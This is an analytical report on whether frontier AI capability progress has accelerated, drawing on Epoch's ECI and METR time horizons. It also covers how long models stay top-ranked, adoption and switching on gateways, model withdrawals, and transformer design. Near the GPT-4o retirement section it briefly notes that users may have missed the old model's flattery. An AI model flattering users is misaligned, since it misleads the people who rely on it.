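Epoch AI found the first strong sign of acceleration in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had the highest score at release. For each of 5,000 possible dates, Epoch fitted two straight lines that met at that date. The best fit put the change of pace on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. METR's time horizon series showed a similar acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024.

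With only seventeen data points, the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more numbers to adjust, so Epoch compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalise the extra numbers. When it resampled the data, two lines scored better than one about 90 percent of the time on one criterion and about 80 percent on the other.

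That test compared a trend with a break only against a single straight line. If progress had been speeding up smoothly, two lines would still have fitted better than one, and the software would still have reported a date for the break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) addressed this by comparing eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each shape to the early data, checked its predictions against later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the shapes mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. This is a much harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

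Epoch ran the comparison on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. It also checked that more frequent model releases alone weren't producing the apparent speed-up. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across them, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

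WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't prepared models for such tight limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in pace. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in law or management may not have sped up as much.

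### One step or a rising rate

Suppose one index gains 6 points in its first year and 14 in every year after that. In a second index, each year's gain is 50% larger than the last, so it gains 6, 9, 13.5 and about 20 points. After four years, both have risen by about 48 points. In the fifth year, the first gains 14 points and the second gains about 30.

The first index sped up once, while the second keeps speeding up. A feedback loop strong enough to speed itself up would produce the second pattern. A change of method, such as the spread of reasoning training, can produce the first without any loop. Epoch's April comparison favoured a single acceleration but wasn't conclusive, because several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted individual measures well.

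In September, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with newer models. The top score among reasoning models had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. That gap equals nearly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

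Epoch fitted only straight lines this time, but its scores allow a rough check for a curve. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the top score rose from 136.6 to 150, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year. If the rate had risen by half every year between the same start and end scores, GPT-5 would have scored about 148. This is decent evidence against a rate rising that fast, though the individual scores are uncertain by two or three points. If the rate had risen by 15 percent a year, GPT-5 would have scored about 149.3, which is too close to the straight-line value to tell the two apart.

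The research loop is also very unlikely to have caused any change of pace in 2024 because, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude still led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. Growing investment could have caused such a change, and so could better training methods developed by people.

Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation either. Epoch's first analysis put the break five months before OpenAI released its first one. Among non-reasoning models, the top score barely rose in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, from GPT-4's 126.2 to Claude 3 Opus's 126.5. Over the next year it rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points, so the flat year may be partly an error. But if it was real, progress in non-reasoning models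 was accelerating too.

### Checking the line against later models

Epoch fitted its trend line to models up to Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, so later models provide a test of it. Extended to mid-August, the line implied a top score of 164.5, with a 90 percent prediction interval of about 161 to 170. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot, Google, xAI and others had released new models, but none had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5. The top score was therefore within the interval but two points below the line, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress on the trend.

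A month later the gap had closed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in mid-September, when the line was at 165.8. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Epoch recalculates all the scores whenever it adds results, and GPT-5.6 Sol had gone from 161 to 162 in the meantime, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored a point lower on the August scale, which would still be very close to the line.

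The index depends on which subjects Epoch includes. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. With more programming and less mathematics in the index, Fable 5.1 could have ranked first, and the top score could have differed by a point or two.

By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Extending the September line to that date gives a score of about 168, with an interval of roughly 165 to 174. But Epoch had switched the index to a new statistical method on 4 November, so a fair comparison needs a line fitted to scores from the new method.

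Even with perfectly consistent scores, the check would be slow to detect an acceleration. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year when Fable 5 came out, the top score five months later, in mid-November, would have been about 174, just at the upper edge of the interval. The scores of models released over the summer make it unlikely that progress stopped or became several times faster, but they don't rule out a doubling that began in mid-2026.

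### The same progress in different units

When the ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's FAQ. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days. After two years, the ECI would have risen in a straight line by 28 points, while the time horizon would have grown almost fiftyfold. The same models would therefore appear to improve steadily on one graph and explosively on the other.

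Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that neither graph measures how much better the models have become. To say that progress is accelerating, you need a unit that means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Benchmark scores don't have such a unit. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50 percent better.

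Epoch intends the ECI to have equal steps, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the steps come from the formula, which assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted and stretched. Other curves might fit the scores just as well but space the models differently. Without that assumption, the data mostly show which models are better, not how much better they are.

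Measuring capability in hours has a different problem. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of a little under 5 hours, with Opus 4.6, which has one of about 12. If each extra hour represented the same gain in capability, the step between those two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI before it, which is hard to believe. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child who struggles with multiplication and a doctoral student might take very different times over the same problem without one being thousands of times more capable. Steady improvement in a model would then appear as exponential growth in its time horizon.

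The choice of unit matters less if acceleration means a shorter doubling time, because a horizon that doubles at a steady pace appears as a straight line on the ECI. The test on either measure is then whether the line bends upward. For a feedback loop, though, the most useful unit would be how much a model speeds up research. That speedup could grow at an increasing rate while the ECI rises steadily, so a straight line on the ECI doesn't rule out a strengthening loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain from each extra ECI point is already growing.

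Lewis also thinks the tests might explain the 2024 break. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many involve the multi-step problems that reasoning models are good at. If the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady improvement could look like a sudden acceleration when the new tests enter the data. METR's tasks also come from different sets. The shortest quarter come from one set and most of the rest from another, and measured progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the first set. The two series may therefore share a flaw, in which case their agreement wouldn't confirm the acceleration.

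Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration, which fits the idea and Epoch's explanation about tight limits equally well. New tests could also spread out a real acceleration so that progress looks linear.

One comparison suggests that the choice of tasks can substantially affect measured progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Changing the tasks made measured progress about 26 percent faster, a difference more than half as large as the acceleration Epoch found in METR's series.

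### Running out of hard enough tests

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored 88 percent. The two models are only 12.5 points apart on the ECI. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, with the steepest rise in the middle. A benchmark whose difficulty falls between two models can therefore make a moderate gap in capability look much larger.

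Near the top of the same curve, large differences in capability produce small differences in score. At 95 percent, an extra ECI point raises the score by only a fifth as much as it does at 50 percent. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using a simplified version of Epoch's formula. A score of 50 percent on FrontierMath's hardest problems puts a model at 161.6 on the ECI, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent puts it at 176, give or take 4. Four points is more than three months of progress at the recent rate, so a saturated test can't show whether the latest model is on the trend line or well above it.

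Epoch deals with this by adding harder tests. It was tracking 13 new benchmarks in early July 2026, on top of nine the month before, and seven of the 13 count towards the ECI, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The harder tests keep the index useful for comparing new models. But models from 2026 and 2023 have been tested on mostly different benchmarks, so any error in how the formula links those benchmarks becomes an error in the trend.

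METR has had more trouble finding hard tasks, because it should ideally time people on each one, and paying experts for days of work is slow and expensive. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

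The error bars were already very wide by then. Metavert lists a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, so the true horizon could be less than a working day or more than a working week. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

The shape of the trend is uncertain for the same reason. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, and it could have shortened all at once or gradually. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the newer data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A reply to the post points out that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 rule out some of these curves. Its author expects the best fit over the whole period to be either a straight line on the logarithmic scale or one that bends slightly upwards.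 Only the upward bend would mean that progress is accelerating, and the two would be hard to tell apart for several years.

### Were the models of 2026 above the trend?

Opus 4.6 was the first model of 2026 that seemed to break the pattern. METR measured it at 12 hours, while a doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025 would give about 7.2 hours by February. But 7.2 hours is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 was two points below Epoch's line and more than a point below GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day.

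GPT-6 Astra gives a stronger reason to suspect a break. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. That is years ahead of an earlier forecast by the same researchers. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

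GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right on these tasks, so the full range of estimates runs from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. This is evidence of a jump in one ability, but it comes from one model, and that model was almost exactly on the trend line for the ECI. Most users let a model write out its reasoning, so a model that can do more without writing it out isn't necessarily much better at finishing their work.

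Models also seem to be much further along in some abilities than in others. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four axes and finds that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. Human experts are still ahead on fluid intelligence (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems), though on a straight-line trend models would pass the best of them in 2027 or 2028. A single index can stay on its trend line even when some abilities are improving much faster than others.

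There is also a good argument that the faster pace since 2024 is temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can easily multiply its spending on reinforcement learning by ten from 1 percent of the budget, but not from 50 percent. The 2024 acceleration would then be a one-off gain from scaling up a method that had previously received little spending. The ECI showed no clear slowdown up to mid-September 2026, though a slowdown would take as long to detect as a speed-up.

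Epoch's scores suggest how Anthropic could be improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, while the ECI rises at a steady rate. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It rose another 15.5 points in the next eight months or so, up to Fable 5, or about 22 points a year. That is 1.7 times as fast, close to METR's figure of 1.9. But Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, and Fable 5 was in the lead, so part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, which doesn't make the best available model improve any faster.

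Once a company is in front, its gains are no longer catching up, so if Anthropic keeps gaining 22 points a year from here, the top score will have to rise above its trend line. This may take some time to show in a public index, which only includes released models. According to Globaia, METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher than the company's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

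## Deployment records: how soon models are overtaken, dropped and withdrawn

The model with the top score can change every few weeks, even when that score rises at a steady rate. Users may stay with a model for months after it loses the top score, or leave before then for a cheaper one. Its maker may keep running it long after most users have left.

### How long the best model stays the best

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counted 17 leaders from then until June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest of these leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) puts the typical lead at about 41 days.

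The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two interpretations of this history. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to match it, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both are probably true, but they concern how far apart companies are, and neither requires progress to have sped up.

Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, but warns that some increases are within the margin of error. The table shows how much this matters for the twelve leads that began and ended between September 2024 and June 2026, based on Epoch's September 2026 data. In the last column, a newer model counts as clearly beating an older one only if its whole 90 percent interval, the range that probably contains its true score, lies above the older model's interval.

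| Model | Released | Days on top | Gain that ended the lead | Days until clearly beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 96 | 6.0 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 104 | 2.0 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 | 2.4 | 129 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 55 | 0.5 | 113 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 58 | 2.5 | 184 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 | 0.3 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 | 2.8 | 65 |
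| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | 2.0 | 107 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 | 1.2 | 133 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 | 2.3 | over 189 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 | 3.2 | over 161 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 47 | 0.8 | over 112 |

(The o1 figure is six days longer than in Epoch's own count because the newer data give a later release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 has no interval, since Epoch fixes its score at 150.)

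The median lead lasted 52 days. But ten of the twelve leads ended when a new model scored less than three points higher, including three where the gain was less than one point, and the intervals for recent models extend about two to three points either way. Gemini 3 Pro held the top score for 23 days, but no model clearly beat it for 107 days. GPT-5.3 Codex led for four weeks, and no model had clearly beaten it by the end of the data, 27 weeks after its release.

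The stricter rule requires a somewhat larger gap than necessary. If two scores each have an interval of three points either way, the intervals only separate at a gap of six points, but a gap of about 4.2 would be convincing if the errors are independent. The true figures lie somewhere between the two columns.

If a model must clearly beat the current leader to replace it, the successive leaders are o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The first five each led for between 96 and 120 days, with a median of 107, or about three and a half months. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found the same spacing on a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where gains of at least three points arrived about every 3.5 months. So even when small gains don't count, models are overtaken within months, though mostly not within weeks.

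Refitting the index can change which model led. In the scores behind Epoch's count of 17 leaders, Claude Fable 5 had 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3, so Fable 5 never led. By September, refits had raised their scores to 162.5 and 161.7, which retroactively put Fable 5 in the lead from June onward.

### Shorter leads without faster progress

Leads got shorter. The five from o1-mini up to GPT-5 lasted 66 days on average, and the seven from GPT-5 up to Claude Fable 5 averaged 44. The top score rose by about 15 points a year in both periods, so leads shortened because the average step shrank from 2.7 points to 1.8, not because progress sped up.

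Leads may also have stopped getting shorter. Claude Fable 5 led for at least 65 days, from 9 June 2026 to 13 August, the date of the last model in Epoch AI's data. That was longer than any lead since o1's. GPT-6 Astra had passed it by mid-September. One long lead could easily be chance, but it counts against the idea that each turn of the loop must be quicker than the last.

In the same table, OpenAI models held the top score on 596 of the 635 days (94 percent), and Google models held it twice, for 16 and 23 days. In seven of the twelve replacements, one OpenAI model replaced another. Two of those seven new leaders, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were versions of the previous leader that use more computing on each answer. A model's short lead is therefore weak evidence that its maker's lead is short.

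### How soon open-weight models catch up

An open-weight model can make a paid model less valuable just by matching it, because anyone can then download much the same ability.

One measure of the delay is the age of the frontier's scores when an open-weight model reaches them. DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.7, above the four-month-old o1-mini and below the one-month-old o1, so it was between one and four months behind. The same calculation gives about seven months for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, seven to eight for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and four to five for Moonshot's Kimi K3 a month later.

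These figures roughly agree with an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Nationality is an imperfect proxy for openness, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, but most of the best open-weight models have been Chinese. Raschka's more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to place the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

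Open models' lag behind closed ones has grown and shrunk over time, and it depends on the measure. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, Tunguz describes open and closed models as performing about equally for nearly a year after R1, until closed models pulled ahead in 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

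A gap of three to eight months counts against the strongest version of the feedback loop, because the companies with the most users and revenue should be pulling steadily away, and on these measures they aren't. The gap isn't decisive evidence, though, because the followers can distil the leaders' models.

### Why counting releases misleads

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that about 1.8 new models a day, or some 650 a year, went live in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. Tunguz counted only models from major developers and still found about 20 new ones a month, with no upward or downward trend since November 2025. At one large step every 3.5 months, that is about 70 releases per step.

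Epoch's data show the same imbalance. Epoch scored nearly 60 models released between January and mid-August 2026, and four of them set a new top score.

Many of the other models were never meant to take the lead. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, which count as three models. They scored 161, 159 and 156, and none passed Claude Fable 5. Other releases are small updates to an existing model or versions tuned for one kind of work, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, which scored half a point lower than Kimi K2.6.

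A higher version number doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149 in April 2026, three points below the Grok 4.20 of two months earlier. Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5 points below the March version, a difference well within the error bars. A company could also double its number of releases by naming every monthly update separately, without making the models any better for users.

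Still, a business that tests every new model before deciding whether to adopt it has to run 20 tests a month to keep up with the major developers, even if only one model in 70 matters.

### What a half-life of six weeks means

The most dramatic figure about users is Vercel's half-life of six weeks. It comes from AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from a developer's program to whichever company's model the developer has named. According to Cawley's headline, most of this traffic runs on models less than two months old.

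The two figures are consistent. If new models arrive steadily and traffic to each one halves every six weeks, about 63 percent of the traffic will be on models under two months old. After six months, a model will have about 5 percent of its original traffic.

Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025), from a company that makes software for monitoring AI applications, put the effective life of a model at about six months, because several of the top 20 models of October 2024 had practically disappeared from its data. Vercel's figure of six weeks, a year later, doesn't necessarily mean that models are being replaced faster. Langfuse looked at when models vanish, and Vercel at when they lose half their traffic. A model whose traffic halves every six weeks would lose about 95% of it in six months, so both figures could describe the same speed.

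Tunguz's figures on customer retention suggest a wider spread. Five months after first using a model, between just under 10 percent and about 40 percent of customers are still using it, depending on the model. With a six-week half-life, 8 percent of customers would remain, close to the bottom of that range. Retention of 40 percent corresponds to a half-life of about 16 weeks.

Growth in total traffic can also produce a short half-life when half-life is measured by share of traffic. In the week of 1 December 2025, the most used model on OpenRouter was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12 percent. By late November 2026 the weekly total had reached 250 trillion. If all of Grok's users had stayed and kept sending the same number of tokens, its share would still have fallen to about 0.3 percent. Total traffic doubled about every nine weeks over the year, so the share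 of a model with constant usage would have halved about every nine weeks.

Vercel's traffic grew more slowly, by 29 percent in June. At that pace, the half-life would be about 12 weeks even if no users switched. Much of the six-week figure therefore reflects real switching, though perhaps less than the headline suggests.

### Switching to a new version of the same model

Much of the switching between models happens within one family. In the May 2026 edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had taken most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month. GLM-5.2 rose even faster, accounting for 76 percent of its family's June tokens although it was available for only the second half of the month (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026).

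Vercel notes that the older Claude versions stayed available throughout, so these teams didn't have to move. It concludes that model companies no longer decide when their customers upgrade. This is partly right, at least for developers on a gateway, who can switch back as easily as they upgraded.

But the speed at which customers switch is a poor measure of how much better the new model is. Sonnet 4.6 scored five points above Sonnet 4.5 on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above Opus 4.6, which is within the error bars, so the older model had hardly lost its value. Yet according to Vercel, Opus 4.7 was taking over the Opus traffic at nearly the same rate. If customers switch as fast for one point as for five, they are probably upgrading because it is easy and the new version is the obvious choice.

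Some users who moved to a newer model may not have chosen to. A program can request a model by an exact, dated name or by a general name that the model's developer points at its newest version. With a general name, the traffic moves on release day, and the programmer may not notice. Defaults in finished products have a larger effect. Suppose a coding tool with 50,000 users changes its default from one Claude model to the next, and 48,000 of them never open the settings menu. The traffic records would show a mass migration, even though a single product manager made the decision.

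Vercel's data can't separate these cases, because a gateway records requests but not the reasons for them. Counting only the customers who changed an exact model name by hand would give a much better estimate of how many thought the old model was no longer good enough.

### Leaving for something cheaper

When customers do switch to another company's model, they often choose a worse one. In April 2026 DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. In May it had 17 percent, according to the June edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). In July only Anthropic had more. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* traces most of the change to consumer products. Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, and most of what Google lost on the gateway went to DeepSeek.

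DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier that spring. The strongest, V4 Pro, scored 149 on the ECI, about 12 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Most of the new traffic went to the smaller V4 Flash, which developers switched to because it was cheap and good enough for the job.

The broadest evidence for this comes from Tunguz, who combined OpenRouter's weekly rankings with Artificial Analysis scores. A model counted as state of the art if its score was within 10 percent of that week's best. Over 30 weeks from November 2025 to May 2026, about 84 percent of tokens went to models below that threshold. In one week of August, six models processed 80 percent of the tokens. Weighted by use, their average score was 77 percent of the best available model's, and their average price was a fortieth of Claude Fable 5's.

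The 84 percent figure covers only the most popular models that OpenRouter names in its rankings, and "within 10 percent" is an arbitrary cutoff on a scale whose units have no fixed meaning. A model could fall below the cutoff only because a rival released a better one that week. But the share was about 82 percent in the first 13 weeks and about 85 percent in the last 13, so it doesn't depend on one unusual launch.

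Token counts also exaggerate the shift, because people use cheap models for bulk work. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models processed 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but received 14 percent of the spending. On OpenRouter, they processed 78 percent of tokens in late November, while closed models received nearly three quarters of the spending. Vercel found that Anthropic received at least 72 percent of June spending in each category of work where mistakes are expensive, such as coding and back-office tasks.

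The claim that a model is obsolete once a better one appears holds reasonably well for customers with good reason to pay for the best, such as a bank that uses AI to check contracts. But for the past year, the best model may have been more than a company that sorts customer emails needed. For that company, the next one will change only the price of the old one, if anything.

### How gateways differ from the rest of the market

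All of this evidence comes from developers who use a gateway largely because they want to switch models easily, so it will overstate how readily everyone else switches. Vercel and OpenRouter have no records of people who use ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, or of companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Tunguz notes that their data therefore probably miss a good deal of frontier use.

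A few heavy users also have a large effect on the totals. On OpenRouter, accounts that behaved like autonomous agents produced 79 percent of the November tokens but only 21 percent of the requests. An agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October was 24 times as long as a person's. If the owners of a few large agents switch models, the token figures may change sharply even though almost everybody else keeps using the same ones.

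The largest teams, those sending over 10 million requests a month through Vercel, regularly used an average of 35 different models. For example, a team might use a cheap model to sort requests and a strong one for difficult reasoning. When such a team moves some of its traffic to another model, it may keep using the old one for a different job.

Larger companies seem to keep using some models much longer. Databricks, which sells data software to big businesses, tracks the models that thousands of them use. On 2 November 2026, its index listed the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic by name and grouped most of the older ones into a single category. One exception was GPT-5 Nano, a very small model that OpenAI had released nearly 15 months earlier, in August 2025. It scored 141 on the ECI, about 25 points below the frontier. Databricks presumably lists it separately because enough customers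 still use it.

This is only one model, and the index doesn't state shares in its text, so we can't use it to estimate how long businesses generally keep models. But it does show that a model can be far behind on every benchmark and still be in regular commercial use after the leading model has changed about eight times.

### When the maker switches a model off

Models take longer to be withdrawn than to be overtaken or dropped, and only withdrawal forces users to stop using them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the date on which each model will become unavailable to developers. The table compares these dates with the release dates for seven well-known models.

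| Model | Released | Scheduled shutdown | Months in service | Days with the top ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 36 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 16 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 27 Oct 2025 | 13 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024 version) | 24 Sep 2024 | 24 Sep 2025 | 12 | 0 |
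| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 5 | 0 |

The median is about 13 months. Claude 3 Opus led for less than six weeks and stayed in service for nearly two years.

The newer models in this small group had shorter lives, but much of that difference comes from how the group was selected. A model released in 2025 can appear in a list of early shutdowns only if its maker retired it quickly, and any long-lived models from that year were still running. For the same reason, 13 months probably understates the typical life. A fair test would follow every model released in a given year until the last one was retired.

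GPT-4.5 is an exception because it became obsolete within months because of its cost, not because its successor was more capable. OpenAI announced the model's shutdown less than seven weeks after its release, on the day GPT-4.1 was introduced. The two models have practically the same ECI score, 137.6 and 137.5, but GPT-4.5 was larger and far more expensive to run, and it occupied chips that OpenAI wanted for other things.

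A company can withdraw a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle bring any of them back. It also kept Claude 3 Opus in its chat app for paying customers after the model's shutdown date for developers.

Governments can also withdraw a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within four days developers on Vercel's gateway were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to the established Opus 4.8. On 12 June a US export-control directive took effect, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. The suspension had nothing to do with the model's quality, and it made Fable 5 unavailable for almost three weeks while it had the highest ECI score of any model.

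### The return of GPT-4o

The best-known withdrawal is that of GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT and moved everyone to the new one. GPT-5 was a large upgrade by the usual measures, scoring about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI.

Many users were furious. Some had built their work around how the old model behaved, and others missed its warmth and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much users valued GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways.

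The episode shows that an old model can keep its value after a better one arrives. These users had free access to a much stronger replacement and preferred a model that was 15 months old. Benchmarks don't measure tone or familiarity, which may matter more than mathematical ability to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening. Their preference is also somewhat troubling, because some of what they missed may have been the old model's flattery.

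OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 and its successors the default for everyone and offered GPT-4o only to paying subscribers, who had to select it from a menu.

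## Design comparisons: how often the architecture itself changes

The T in GPT stands for transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Companies have retired dozens of language models since then, and nearly all the replacements have been transformers. If a design becomes obsolete when makers stop using it, the transformer is still not obsolete after nine years.

### How a transformer works

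A transformer turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, which come in two kinds.

Attention layers move information between tokens. In the sentence "The soup was too hot, so Ana let it cool," the model computes a query for "it", which is a list of numbers representing what kind of earlier token would be relevant. It also computes a key for each earlier token and combines the query with each key to get a score. If "soup" scores 3, "Ana" 1 and "hot" 0, and we ignore the other words, the model raises e to each score and divides each result by the total to get weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each token also has a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model adds up the values in those proportions, so the numbers for "it" then contain mostly information about soup.

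Feed-forward layers process each token separately. They multiply the numbers representing the token by a large table of parameters, shrink most of the negative results to near zero, and then multiply by a second table.

The model adds each layer's output to the numbers it already had and moves on to the next layer. After the final layer, it converts the last token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

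The software keeps every token's keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, and the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Many of the changes since 2019 have tried to reduce this memory use and computation.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who draws diagrams of published language models, remarks that DeepSeek V3, from the end of 2024, is still very similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. The table compares GPT-2 with four models from 2026, using figures from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The last column gives the memory each extra token of text takes up.

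| Model | Released | Parameters | Share used per token | Layers that look back | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 48 attention | 300 KB |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Feb 2026 | 230 billion | 4.3% | 62 attention | 248 KB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 3.1% | 61 compressed attention | 9.6 KB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Jun 2026 | 550 billion | 10% | 12 attention, 48 Mamba-2 | 12 KB |
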